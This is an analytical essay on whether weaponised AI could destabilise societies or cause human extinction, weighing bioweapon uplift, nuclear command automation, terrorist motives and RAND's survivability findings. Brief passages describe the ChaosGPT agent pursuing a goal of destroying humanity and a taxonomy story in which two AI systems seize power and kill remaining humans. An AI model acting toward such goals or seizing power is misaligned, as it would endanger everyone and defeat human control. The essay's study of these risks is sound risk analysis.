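# Weaponised AI as a Route to Mass Destabilisation and Human Extinction

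## What weaponisation, destabilisation and extinction mean

Weaponising artificial intelligence (AI) means using it as a weapon, using it to build weapons, or giving it some control over existing weapons. Some researchers think weaponised AI could break down order across whole societies, or even cause human extinction. Others accept that it could kill enormous numbers of people but doubt that any weapon could kill everyone. Still others think talk of extinction exaggerates what the technology can do and distracts from harm already under way.

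Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as how viruses spread, how officers respond to a false alarm, and how quickly a power grid recovers. Some of it is about words, because "weaponisation" and "existential risk" each have several meanings. A writer who switches between meanings can make a modest finding look like proof of a much larger claim.

### Three senses of weaponisation

AI can be the weapon itself. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, and the usual example is a drone. According to *AI Risk*, a web overview by the San Francisco non-profit Center for AI Safety, the first reported use of a lethal autonomous weapon was of a Kargu 2 drone in Libya in 2020. Software that breaks into other people's computers on its own and damages them is also a weapon of this kind. Lawyers judge such weapons mainly under international humanitarian law,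 which limits the methods and weapons that may be used in war.

AI can also help people make weapons. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes a clear example, in which researchers deliberately set software for finding new medicines to optimise for harm. According to the Center for AI Safety, the software produced about 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in a few hours. The output was a list of molecules, and making or spreading any of them would have required separate work. Specialists group chemical weapons with biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN.

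This kind of help can come from a narrow scientific tool or from a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. (The UK government uses "frontier AI" in much the same sense.) In either case, the important measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than with other available tools, such as internet search. A chatbot that repeats information from a library book gives very little uplift, even if the information is alarming.

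Finally, AI can help control weapons that armies already have. In nuclear warning and command, for example, software might interpret satellite signals, advise a commander or, at the extreme, order a launch. This would change how people decide to use the warheads without changing the warheads themselves. The news site DailyAI quotes the arms-control adviser Michael Klare, who warns that these systems malfunction inexplicably and that skilled opponents can fool them.

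Evidence about one of these uses rarely applies to another. For example, a trial of whether a chatbot helps a novice grow a virus does not show whether a general would trust a false alarm. The uses also differ in motive. A poisoner wants people to die, whereas a government that automates its nuclear response may want to deter an attack. This is one reason *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists war between great powers separately from misuse, and why Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, put bioterrorism under "malicious use" but autonomous weapons under "AI race".

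### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse occurs when a person, group or state intentionally uses AI to cause harm. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, similarly distinguishes "misuse risks" from "accident risks" such as a takeover by a power-seeking AI. Its examples of misuse include a war of extinction that people wage with an aligned AI, meaning one that does what its owners want, so solving misalignment would not remove that danger.

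Authors define misuse differently. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also counts incautious actors who cause a catastrophe by accident as misusers, which would include a careless laboratory.

A malicious person and a misaligned AI can cause disaster with the same weapon because most of the causal chain is the same. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, breaks a CBRN disaster into a hazard (a model with CBRN capabilities), an event (the release of an agent) and a consequence (mass injury and death). Chin assigns this chain to a human with bad intentions, but the hazard, release and deaths would be the same if a misaligned system took that person's place. Under the MIT AI Risk Repository's definitions, which *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) adopts, dangerous capabilities may likewise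 cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or simple failure.

So a finding about how lethal an engineered virus could be matters to both debates, while a finding about how many terrorists want to kill everyone matters only to the debate on misuse. Similarly, some remedies address both dangers and others only one. Checking customers' identities, which Chin lists among the measures against intentional harm, may stop a would-be poisoner, but it does little about an AI system that pursues its own aims inside the company that built it.

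ChaosGPT was close to the boundary between misuse and misalignment. A month after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, a developer used the model to run an autonomous agent with the goal of "destroying humanity". According to the Center for AI Safety, the agent compiled research on nuclear weapons, recruited other AIs and wrote tweets, but had no means of carrying out its goal. This was misuse because a person chose the goal, even though the software chose the steps. It would have been misalignment if the agent had replaced that goal with one that nobody gave it.

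Neither "weaponisation" nor "destabilisation" implies a disaster of a particular size. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes a similar point about loss of control, which it says would not necessarily be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. It adds that catastrophe is also possible without loss of control, for instance through malicious use.

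### The ladder from destabilisation to extinction

Mass destabilisation, the least severe of these outcomes, is the breakdown of order, government or peace across a society or between states, short of extinction. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Political Instability* defines instability more narrowly, within single states, as the erosion or breakdown of governing capacity, legitimacy or social cohesion in ways that make violent conflict significantly more likely. One of its examples is El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras, where violence by gangs and drug traffickers has pushed murder rates to among the highest in the world and forced more than two million people from their homes since 2019. Destabilisation on this scale can occur while the world's population continues to grow.

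A global catastrophe does serious harm worldwide but leaves survivors who could recover. Chin defines "catastrophic" as around several million deaths or more, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Existential catastrophe, the most severe category, is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment alongside extinction. Under permanent disempowerment, billions of people might live on under a power they could never remove. An estimate of "existential risk" may therefore include outcomes in which many people survive.

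The gaps between these levels of harm are very unequal. About eight billion people are alive. An attack that killed eight million of them would be among the worst crimes in history, yet it would kill one person in a thousand. A disaster that killed 99 people in every hundred would leave 80 million, nearly the population of Germany. Whether those survivors could feed themselves and rebuild would depend on farming, climate and isolation as much as on the weapon. A study by RAND, an American research organisation, examines the gap between a disaster of that size and extinction, threat by threat.

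For a route to extinction that climbs the ladder one rung at a time, the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{route}) = P(D) \times P(C \mid D) \times P(E \mid C, D)$$

Here $D$ is mass destabilisation, $C$ is global catastrophe and $E$ is extinction. The bar means "given that", so $P(C \mid D)$ is the chance of a global catastrophe once a society has broken down. A demonstration that AI-written propaganda can bring down a government would be evidence about $P(D)$, but it would not change the other two terms, and if either of those is tiny, so is the product. Some routes skip rungs (a pandemic could strike a world at peace), and those need a separate estimate. Evidence that AI can contribute to a lower rung does make the upper ones somewhat more likely, but how much more depends on terms that nobody has measured.

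### Where the label came from

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide for machine-learning researchers, lists eight "speculative" hazards and failure modes. The first is weaponization. The second is enfeeblement, in which people hand so much to machines that they lose the ability to govern themselves, and the third is eroded epistemics, a decline in shared reasoning caused by floods of misinformation. The other five are proxy misspecification (a system pursues a flawed measure of what people want), value lock-in, emergent functionality, deception and power-seeking.

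Their claim about weaponization is modest. Malicious actors could repurpose AI to be highly destructive, they write, and this could be "an on-ramp to other x-risks", x-risk being short for existential risk. An on-ramp leads to a road; it is not the destination. Their appendix supports the entry with examples of all three kinds of weaponisation: algorithms that outperform humans at aerial combat, chemical weapon discovery, and military leaders' talk of giving AI decisive control over nuclear silos. (One example contains a slip. The appendix credits the chemical discovery to AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, but the study it cites is the drug-discovery experiment.)

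Two points concern how likely an attack is. States may find it hard to hold back, because the country with the most intelligent AI could gain a strategic advantage. Even if every superpower held back and alignment were solved, one malevolent actor would be enough to do harm on a massive scale, since stealing an AI system could be a matter of copying files. Neither point shows that an attack would leave no survivors, and Hendrycks and Mazeika do not claim that it would.

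The label reached the press within a year. On 15 April 2023 Business Insider published *An AI safety expert outlined a range of speculative doomsday scenarios* (Gendron, 2023), an article whose full headline gave weaponization and power-seeking as examples. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, also listed eight risks on its website, again with weaponization first.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* calls for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, dated 30 May 2023, lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also notes that leaders from Meta had not signed.

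The sentence does not mention AI weapons or any other cause. Courthouse News reported that it was kept short intentionally, to unite scientists who might not agree on the most likely risks. Journalists took specific causes from the Center's list. LBC's *Artificial intelligence warning over human extinction*, an explainer from the PA news agency, said AI could lead to extinction by being weaponised, for example to develop new chemical weapons. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* listed weaponisation and the destabilising of society as separate scenarios, the second arising from misinformation. It also quoted the phrase "pervasive surveillance and oppressive censorship", which appears word for word in the 2022 appendix, so the scenarios can be traced back to it.

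These newspaper reports omit the words "speculative" and "on-ramp", though the newspapers may not be to blame. DigitalRosh's *8 Examples of AI Risk*, a third-party paraphrase of the Center's list, says that weaponization poses existential risks and increases political destabilization. It is a weak source, but if the paraphrase is accurate, the Center had already presented weaponization as a danger in itself rather than a possible route to one.

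The *International AI Safety Report* and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* instead cite the sentence as a sign of concern about loss of control. The same signatures have thus been used to support two theories of how extinction would happen, and they don't show which of the two the signatories had in mind, if either. Polls that reuse the wording have the same limitation, because agreeing that a risk deserves priority is weak evidence of which weapon, if any, the respondent fears. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the sentence in July 2023, compared with roughly 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

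Lawyers took up the sentence almost at once. In August 2023, more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center to draft a research agenda on law and AI safety, according to Lawfare. An essay in Noema argues that developers should be liable for the risk, and cites the signatures of three chief executives as proof that developers recognise it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. Druzin is himself a signatory. The paper also records that Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, repeated the sentence to the UN General Assembly in September 2023. Legal arguments of this kind often rely on the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventing serious or irreversible harm.

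### The risk equation, applied to a virus

Hendrycks and Mazeika also borrowed a tool from safety engineering that helps to separate the rungs:

$$\text{Risk} = \frac{\text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}}{\text{Ability to cope}}$$

Hazard is how severe and widespread a source of danger is. Exposure is how much people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. Ability to cope covers response and recovery. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation notional and use the multiplication sign only to show that the factors interact.

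For an airborne virus designed with the help of AI, the hazard includes its lethality and the number of people able to make it. Exposure depends on travel, crowding and how early anyone notices the outbreak. Vulnerability depends on immunity and general health, while vaccines, hospitals and working food supplies make up the ability to cope. Interventions can target each factor. The Center for AI Safety proposes strict access controls on AI with biological research capabilities, which would reduce the hazard, and early detection of pathogens in wastewater, which would reduce exposure.

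Invented numbers, treated as plain fractions, show how the factors combine. If the virus reaches 60% of humanity, 80% of those people lack immunity, and half of the people it infects die, the product is 0.24, or about 1.9 billion deaths among eight billion people. A treatment that saved half of the dying would double the ability to cope and reduce the toll to just under a billion. Even without treatment, about six billion people would survive. Extinction requires every fraction to be at or very near one everywhere, with nothing to offset it.

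AI can raise the hazard in two ways. It can enable more people to make a virus that experts could already make, which makes attacks more frequent but does not increase the harm that the worst single attack could do. It can also help to design a deadlier virus, which does increase that harm. Evidence that AI enables more people to make existing viruses bears strongly on the risk of global catastrophe but only weakly on the risk of extinction, unless many attackers strike at once.

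The equation breaks down for existential catastrophes. Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that such events are permanent by definition, so the equation shows their risk as "limitlessly great". That result comes from dividing by zero, and it holds for any event already classed as existential, whether a virus or an asteroid. Weighting by probability does not help, because any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is still infinite. The equation therefore cannot establish that a particular virus belongs in that class. That depends on whether the virus could reach people on remote islands, whether some of them would resist it, and whether the survivors could still grow food.

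## The case that weaponised AI could end humanity

People who fear that weaponised AI could end humanity rarely claim that a suitable weapon exists today. They claim that current trends lead to a world in which many people could build one, and that such a world would not last long. No single author sets out the whole argument, but its parts fit together like this:

1. AI reduces the skill and money a person needs in order to kill on a massive scale.
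2. Access to capable AI spreads, because prices fall, companies publish their models and thieves copy them.
3. Of the many people and governments with access, a few want extreme harm, or will risk it to get something else they want.
4. Defenders have to stop every attack, whereas attackers have to succeed only once.
5. Catastrophe therefore becomes likely sooner or later, unless something changes about the technology, who can use it, or how closely states watch its users.

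This conclusion concerns catastrophe. To extend it to extinction, proponents must also show that an attack could kill everyone, and they have written far less about that than about the rest of the argument.

### The vulnerable world

The general form of the argument comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper about technology in general. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has been lucky not to draw one yet, and notes that a technology cannot be uninvented.

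Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later research showed that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of glass and some metal had been enough. A government could ban nuclear physics, but explaining the ban would reveal the secret, and the physicists who lost their jobs would try to guess the reason. After the first explosions, it could confiscate glass and batteries. In his optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, under constant surveillance and the threat of summary execution. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb.

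Nick Bostrom hypothesises that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. The world has no dependable way of solving global coordination problems. And motives vary so much that a few actors, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. The more damage each use of a weapon does, the fewer people need to be able to use it for the world to be vulnerable. Many people would need access to a bomb that destroys one city, but only a few would need access to a plague that crosses continents.

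Bostrom gives synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, as an example of a field that might produce a black ball. The argument about weaponised AI adds that AI puts this engineering within an amateur's reach. Bostrom thinks general protection against black balls would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. A narrower measure would be to stop selling DNA synthesis machines to anyone who wants one and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order.

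The paper offers less support for the claim that humanity could go extinct than its title might suggest. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. That death toll would be about 1.2 billion people, leaving 6.8 billion alive. He mentions a stricter version of his hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, but sets it aside because the lower threshold is already bad enough to make people reconsider their objections to mass surveillance. He leaves open whether the weaker version is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

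The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups can do more damage than they used to. In a reply, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing this trend, whether with bombs, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that unlikely but extreme scenarios are a bad basis for policy.

### Cheaper weapons and wider access

Proponents have much more data on what an attacker needs than on what attackers have done. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens, and say that the cost of gene synthesis halves roughly every 15 months. At that rate, synthesis that costs $10,000 today would cost about $40 in ten years. They argue that AI assistants could supply the remaining expertise and raise the number of people able to create new pathogens by orders of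 magnitude.

This does not fully answer Hanson, who asked about harm. Proponents can reply that a record of past harm would not reveal a weapon that nobody has used yet. That is true, but the record would look the same if no such weapon were coming.

The forum essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* explains why the worry centres on biology more than on nuclear weapons. Someone with perfect advice about building a nuclear bomb would still need enrichment plants and heavy industry. For biological weapons, the essay argues, the laboratory is comparatively affordable and the main obstacle is knowing what to do in it, so good advice removes much more of the difficulty. Researchers can measure how much current models help in practice.

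The essay calls the spread of access "proliferation by default". A model that helps a medical researcher understand viruses, or a security tester find weaknesses in software, has skills that are also useful for making weapons. Once somebody steals, sells or publishes the model, anyone with a copy can use those skills. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the least cautious developer may decide for everyone whether a dangerous model is released. If ten research groups each have such a model and nine keep theirs private, the tenth can still publish its own.

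Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, is especially concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In ERR's *TI pioneer*, an interview for Estonia's public broadcaster, he warns that within about a year such models could become so capable that releasing them would be like handing weapons to billions of people. Users can remove the safeguards, and he sees no way to stop software from spreading. He therefore proposes that manufacturers build a permanent lock into the chips.

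In an AFP interview carried in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, Russell said in September 2026 that he thought the risk "in the next year or two" was higher from human misuse, such as an AI-enabled terror attack. He was comparing this with the risk from an out-of-control future AI, which he said might spread new pathogens or provoke a nuclear war, and he stressed that such existential fears do not concern current systems. He was therefore describing misuse as the greater risk in the near term, not as the most likely cause of extinction.

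The near-term disasters Russell describes are also much smaller than human extinction. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman reports Russell's examples of a "Chernobyl-scale" AI disaster: a cyberattack that blacks out a whole country or paralyses its banks and markets for weeks, or an engineered pathogen, which for now would still require human help. Russell put the death toll of Chernobyl at around 4,000 and that of COVID-19 at 20 million, or about one in 400 people worldwide.

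### People who want everyone dead

Of the eight billion people alive, at least one probably wants to kill all the others. Hendrycks and colleagues note that sociopaths and psychopaths make up around 3% of the population, which would be 240 million people worldwide, but lacking a conscience is very different from wanting humanity extinct. A better guide to how many people would attack humanity is the record of groups that have tried or threatened something similar.

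In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) define existential terrorism broadly, as violence by individuals or non-state groups that might cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation. They think at least a handful of people have almost certainly concluded, or will conclude, that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems. They quote the astronomer Martin Rees, who imagines millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine, so that one person's irrationality or even error could kill everyone.

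No such button exists yet, and a lone attacker would find it very hard to build one. A group would have better odds, but its members would all have to want human extinction, and few ideologies lead to that goal. Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three that might. Some religious and other apocalyptic movements believe the corrupt world must perish so a better one can replace it. Some extreme environmentalists think the rest of nature would be better off without people. And a strong form of negative utilitarianism, the view that morality is about reducing suffering, could imply that a painless end to all human life would be a kindness. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted this last view.

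Few groups have planned destruction on a global scale, and some of those wanted survivors. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, hoped to start an apocalyptic war from which its leader would emerge as a new Christ. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as an earthquake machine. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands. RISE, a radical environmental group, planned to kill off the rest of humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries, so it needed the planet to remain habitable. A group like that could still cause extinction by mistake if its weapon spread further than it intended.

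Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the ambition of such groups has vastly exceeded their capability. They rate the chance that terrorists will cause extinction or global collapse in the near and medium term as "extremely low". They consider engineered microbes the only existing weapon that is both a possible direct threat to humanity and plausibly within terrorists' own means. Terrorists might instead provoke a nuclear war by faking a missile warning or framing a rival state for an attack, but this would work only if leaders reacted exactly as the terrorists needed at a tense moment.

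Less capable terrorists could also sabotage a mission to deflect an asteroid, though this would matter only if an asteroid were heading for Earth. Or an ordinary attack might frighten a government into hunting the culprits with a superintelligent AI released without safeguards. Plans that depend less on rare circumstances generally require enormous skill.

AI could change the second half of that trade-off, and Kallenborn and Ackerman accept that it may lower the barriers considerably. *AI and Cheap Weapons* uses Aum as its main example. The cult had plenty of money but misunderstood its own weapons, and at one point cultivated a vaccine strain of anthrax in the vain hope that it would be lethal. With technical help, the essay says, its weapons would have been "many orders of magnitude more lethal". Even if that is right, a subway attack a thousand times as deadly would have killed 13,000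 people. Killing eight billion would take an attack about 600 million times as deadly as the original. Better sarin could not achieve that; only a weapon that spreads by itself or triggers other people's weapons could.

### Governments that would accept the risk

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how competition might lead governments to make extinction more likely without wanting it. Autonomous weapons let leaders start a war without sending their own soldiers to die, which removes one of the main political reasons to avoid one. As fighting gets faster, commanders who wait for human judgement fall behind, so they hand more decisions to machines. If several countries automate retaliation, one false alarm could set off a "flash war" before anyone has time to stop it. Bostrom similarly worries about a military technology that makes wars more destructive and favours whoever strikes first.

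Hendrycks and colleagues also imagine military leaders who believe that using AI to automate bioweapons research carries a 10% chance of leaking a deadly pathogen, but that holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. If these leaders regard defeat as the end of everything they value, they may accept the 10% risk, even if the leak could cause extinction.

Both percentages are hypothetical. Suppose the research would remove the danger of defeat altogether, and a leak would kill everyone. The leaders would prefer to go ahead unless they considered extinction about ten times as bad as losing. Their opponents face the same choice. If both sides go ahead, neither has an advantage, so each may be back to an even chance of defeat. If each programme carries an independent 10% risk of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 19%. Both sides would be safer if both held back, but neither can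 trust the other to do so.

Leaders have accepted risks of this size before. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis "somewhere between one out of three and even". But states have also shown restraint. At least 15 countries developed biological weapons in the twentieth century, and such weapons later became taboo, although some states still have programmes. A pathogen that could kill everyone would also kill the side that released it. *AI and Cheap Weapons* concedes that such a weapon has no practical use for most actors, but suggests that a rogue government might build one purely as a deterrent. The pathogen example is therefore more convincing as a case for the risks of research accidents and automated defences than for the risk of deliberate use.

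### The arithmetic of many actors

Kallenborn and Ackerman think existential terrorism would be an extreme case of the Irish Republican Army's old boast that its enemies had to be lucky all the time, while it had to be lucky only once. Even if defenders stop 99% of attempts, 50 attempts give about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds.

A similar calculation shows why the number of potential attackers matters. Let $N$ be the number of independent actors and $p$ the probability that any one of them carries out an attack in a given year. The chance that none of them does is $(1-p)^N$, so:

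$$P(\text{at least one attack}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If 1,000 actors ($N$) each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking in a given year ($p$), the chance of at least one attack would be about 9.5% a year, or 63% over ten years. Each actor would attack only once in 10,000 years on average, so none would look dangerous individually. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured $N$ or $p$.

The same formula can be used to estimate the effect of wider access. If each of the 30,000 people who can already create a pathogen had a one-in-a-million chance of using one in an attack each year, the chance of at least one attack would be about 3% a year. If AI gave the same ability to 300,000 people, the chance would rise to 26%, and with three million it would be 95%. This assumes that the newcomers are as likely to attack as the experts. They might be more likely to try, because they haven't been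 through years of training and supervision, but their inexperience might also make them less likely to succeed.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, because attackers share tools and methods and so tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose they all rely on a method of attack that has a 10% chance of being workable. If it works, each of the 1,000 actors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying it out in any year, and if it doesn't, nobody ever succeeds. Each actor's average chance is still 1 in 10,000 a year, but the chance of at least one attack falls from 9.5% to 6.3% in the first year and from 63% to 10% over ten years.

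The ten-year difference is large because waiting doesn't make an unworkable method work. If the uncertainty is about who will try and who will get lucky, risk accumulates every year and catastrophe eventually comes. But if it is about whether biology permits the weapon at all, the risk stops growing once enough people have tried and failed. Proponents who say that catastrophe is only a matter of time are assuming the first kind of uncertainty, usually without arguing for it.

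Shared methods also make simultaneous attacks more likely. In the example, the chance of two or more attacks in the first year rises from about 0.5% to 2.6%. This matters for extinction because several outbreaks at once would strain defences that could contain a single outbreak.

If the 1,000 willing people had to work in teams of ten, there would be only 100 actors, and with the same $p$ the yearly risk would fall to about 1%. After a first attack, governments would presumably restrict access and watch more people, while imitators might be more inclined to try, so $N$ and $p$ would not stay the same for ten years.

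### From an attack to the death of everyone

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, have tried to describe the last step directly in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which they wrote to answer people who hear that AI could cause extinction and ask "But how?". (Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, according to Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*) Critch and Tsimerman define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and sort the possibilities into five classes by who, if anyone, intends to kill. They illustrate each class with a story, which they present as a possibility and not a forecast.

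| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | Who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots come to dominate the economy and politics, and solar panels replace farmland | Most remaining humans, from starvation and other side effects |
| States | Automated drone fleets answer each border violation with a larger attack | Almost all humans |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases pathogens and keeps a vaccine for its staff | Most humans |
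| Individuals | Small groups rehearse an attack with AI in simulated worlds, then carry it out globally | Most or all humans |
| AI systems | Two AI systems seize power, then use living things, including people, as raw material | All remaining humans |

The stories about states, institutions and individuals describe misuse. In those about states and institutions, nobody sets out to exterminate humanity. Critch and Tsimerman still call the killing intentional, by analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who means to murder one person and kills a crowd has murdered the crowd. Their argument therefore does not depend on finding people who want extinction, such as a doomsday cult, and "intentional omnicide" includes wars that go much further than anyone wanted.

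None of the three misuse stories clearly ends with everyone dead. The company's plan even requires survivors, since the vaccine is meant to protect its employees. The individuals come closest, but they rely on practising in a simulator to "work out all the potential issues" in a plan that would normally have many points of failure. The simulator would have to predict how billions of people and their governments would respond to an attack. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider such attacks so unlikely mainly because attackers would lack the capability, a problem the story assumes AI has solved.

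Hendrycks and colleagues have the same difficulty. They say engineered pandemics could be an existential threat, mainly because they could spread quickly. The omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about a quarter of Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its detection. But a virus can spread quickly without killing most of the people it infects, and Kallenborn and Ackerman note that deadlier pathogens generally spread less easily. The possibility still deserves attention because someone might be able to design a pathogen that is both very deadly and highly contagious. Yet in Hendrycks and colleagues' fictional example of bioterrorism, where an extremist group releases a virus with AI's help, the death toll is in the millions.

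Sienicki and Sienicki say what an argument for extinction would have to add. It must explain why intervention, biological survival, adaptation and preservation would all fail, for populations that live far apart and in very different circumstances. Whether they would all fail is disputed, and it makes an enormous difference to the arithmetic. Let $q$ be the chance that a given attack leaves no survivors. The yearly chance of extinction is then:

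$$P(\text{extinction}) = 1-(1-pq)^N$$

With the earlier 1,000 actors, the annual risk is 9.5% if $q = 1$. If $q$ is 1 in 1,000, the risk is about 1 in 10,000 a year, or 1% over a century. Critch and Tsimerman do not estimate $q$, and no past attack provides a way to measure it.

Proponents can accept the lower figure and still think the danger deserves urgent attention. One chance in 10,000 of killing eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to 800,000 deaths a year. Gowers similarly calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This is a good reason to investigate even a small risk. But the expected number of deaths is only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it, which here depends on a guessed value of $q$.

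## The case that weaponised AI could devastate humanity but hardly exterminate it

Whether an attack could leave no survivors depends largely on what weapons can physically do. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, three researchers at RAND, studied that question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. They conclude that AI could contribute to an enormous catastrophe, but that killing everyone would be extremely hard. Someone who agrees with them can still accept most of the argument about cheap weapons and wide access, and dispute only the final step from catastrophe to extinction.

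An earlier RAND assessment for the US Department of Homeland Security (RAND, 2024) examined AI alongside asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It covered global catastrophes as well as existential ones, whereas the 2025 study is about extinction alone.

### A hypothesis that one scenario could refute

Michael Vermeer, the lead author, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, reasoning that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it by working out how AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try,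 and they did not count disasters that left survivors, however terrible.

A single convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis. But the word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis easy to defend, because a scenario that only might work does not refute it. The team also did not try to estimate a probability. Vermeer notes that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0 to 10%, and he doubts that such numbers help anyone make policy.

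The method can also err in the other direction, because three researchers may fail to think of a workable attack that somebody else, or some future AI, would find. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that a threat that is hard to conceive of need not be improbable. This objection is strongest against claims about weapons that nobody has invented, and weaker against claims about warheads, because their number and explosive power limit what even a very clever attacker could do with them.

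### Nuclear war and nuclear winter

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer thinks even an AI able to launch all of them would probably fail to cause extinction. The explosions could not hit everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland.

Hunger would probably kill more people than the nuclear explosions. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities, factories and oilfields rises into the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight for years, so crops fail. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed survey of the research, cites an estimate that over two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over five billion after one between Russia and the United States. Even if five billion people died, more than three billion would still be alive. Another group of modellers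 expects milder results because, in their view, the fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely.

Vermeer adds that an attacker who aimed at the places with the most fuel to burn would still produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. This comparison offers limited reassurance because people might not survive such an asteroid. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the philosopher Toby Ord thinks the risk of extinction would be high, while others expect some populations to survive.

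Better evidence comes from research on who could still grow food. The five-billion estimate assumes that countries would stop trading food and feed only their own people. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* reports that Australia escapes starvation on the study's map even in the severe scenarios, because wheat would grow relatively well there in the cooler climate. Wheat provides about half of Australia's calories, and the country normally produces enough food to export, as a member of the research team explains in Cosmos' *A nuclear war could starve five billion people*.

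The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* describes a much worse nuclear winter, in which the cold prevents farming for a decade or longer and most people and animals starve. Any survivors would live in a radioactive and toxic environment. Even so, the article calls it "debatable" whether nuclear winter could cause human extinction. If the modelling of Australia is roughly right, farming would continue in some places, which removes the main reason to expect extinction.

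However, people could survive a nuclear winter without keeping a modern society running. In *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption*, Boyd and Wilson tested the common idea that Southern Hemisphere islands could preserve complex societies. They reduced each country's food production figures to match wars that put 5, 27 or 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. Some islands could probably still feed their people, but the collapse of trade could deindustrialise them, and Boyd and Wilson think it a mistake to assume that New Zealand and Australia would keep their institutions and technology intact. This weakens the case that civilisation would continue there much more than the case that humans would survive, since humans lived without industry for most of their history.

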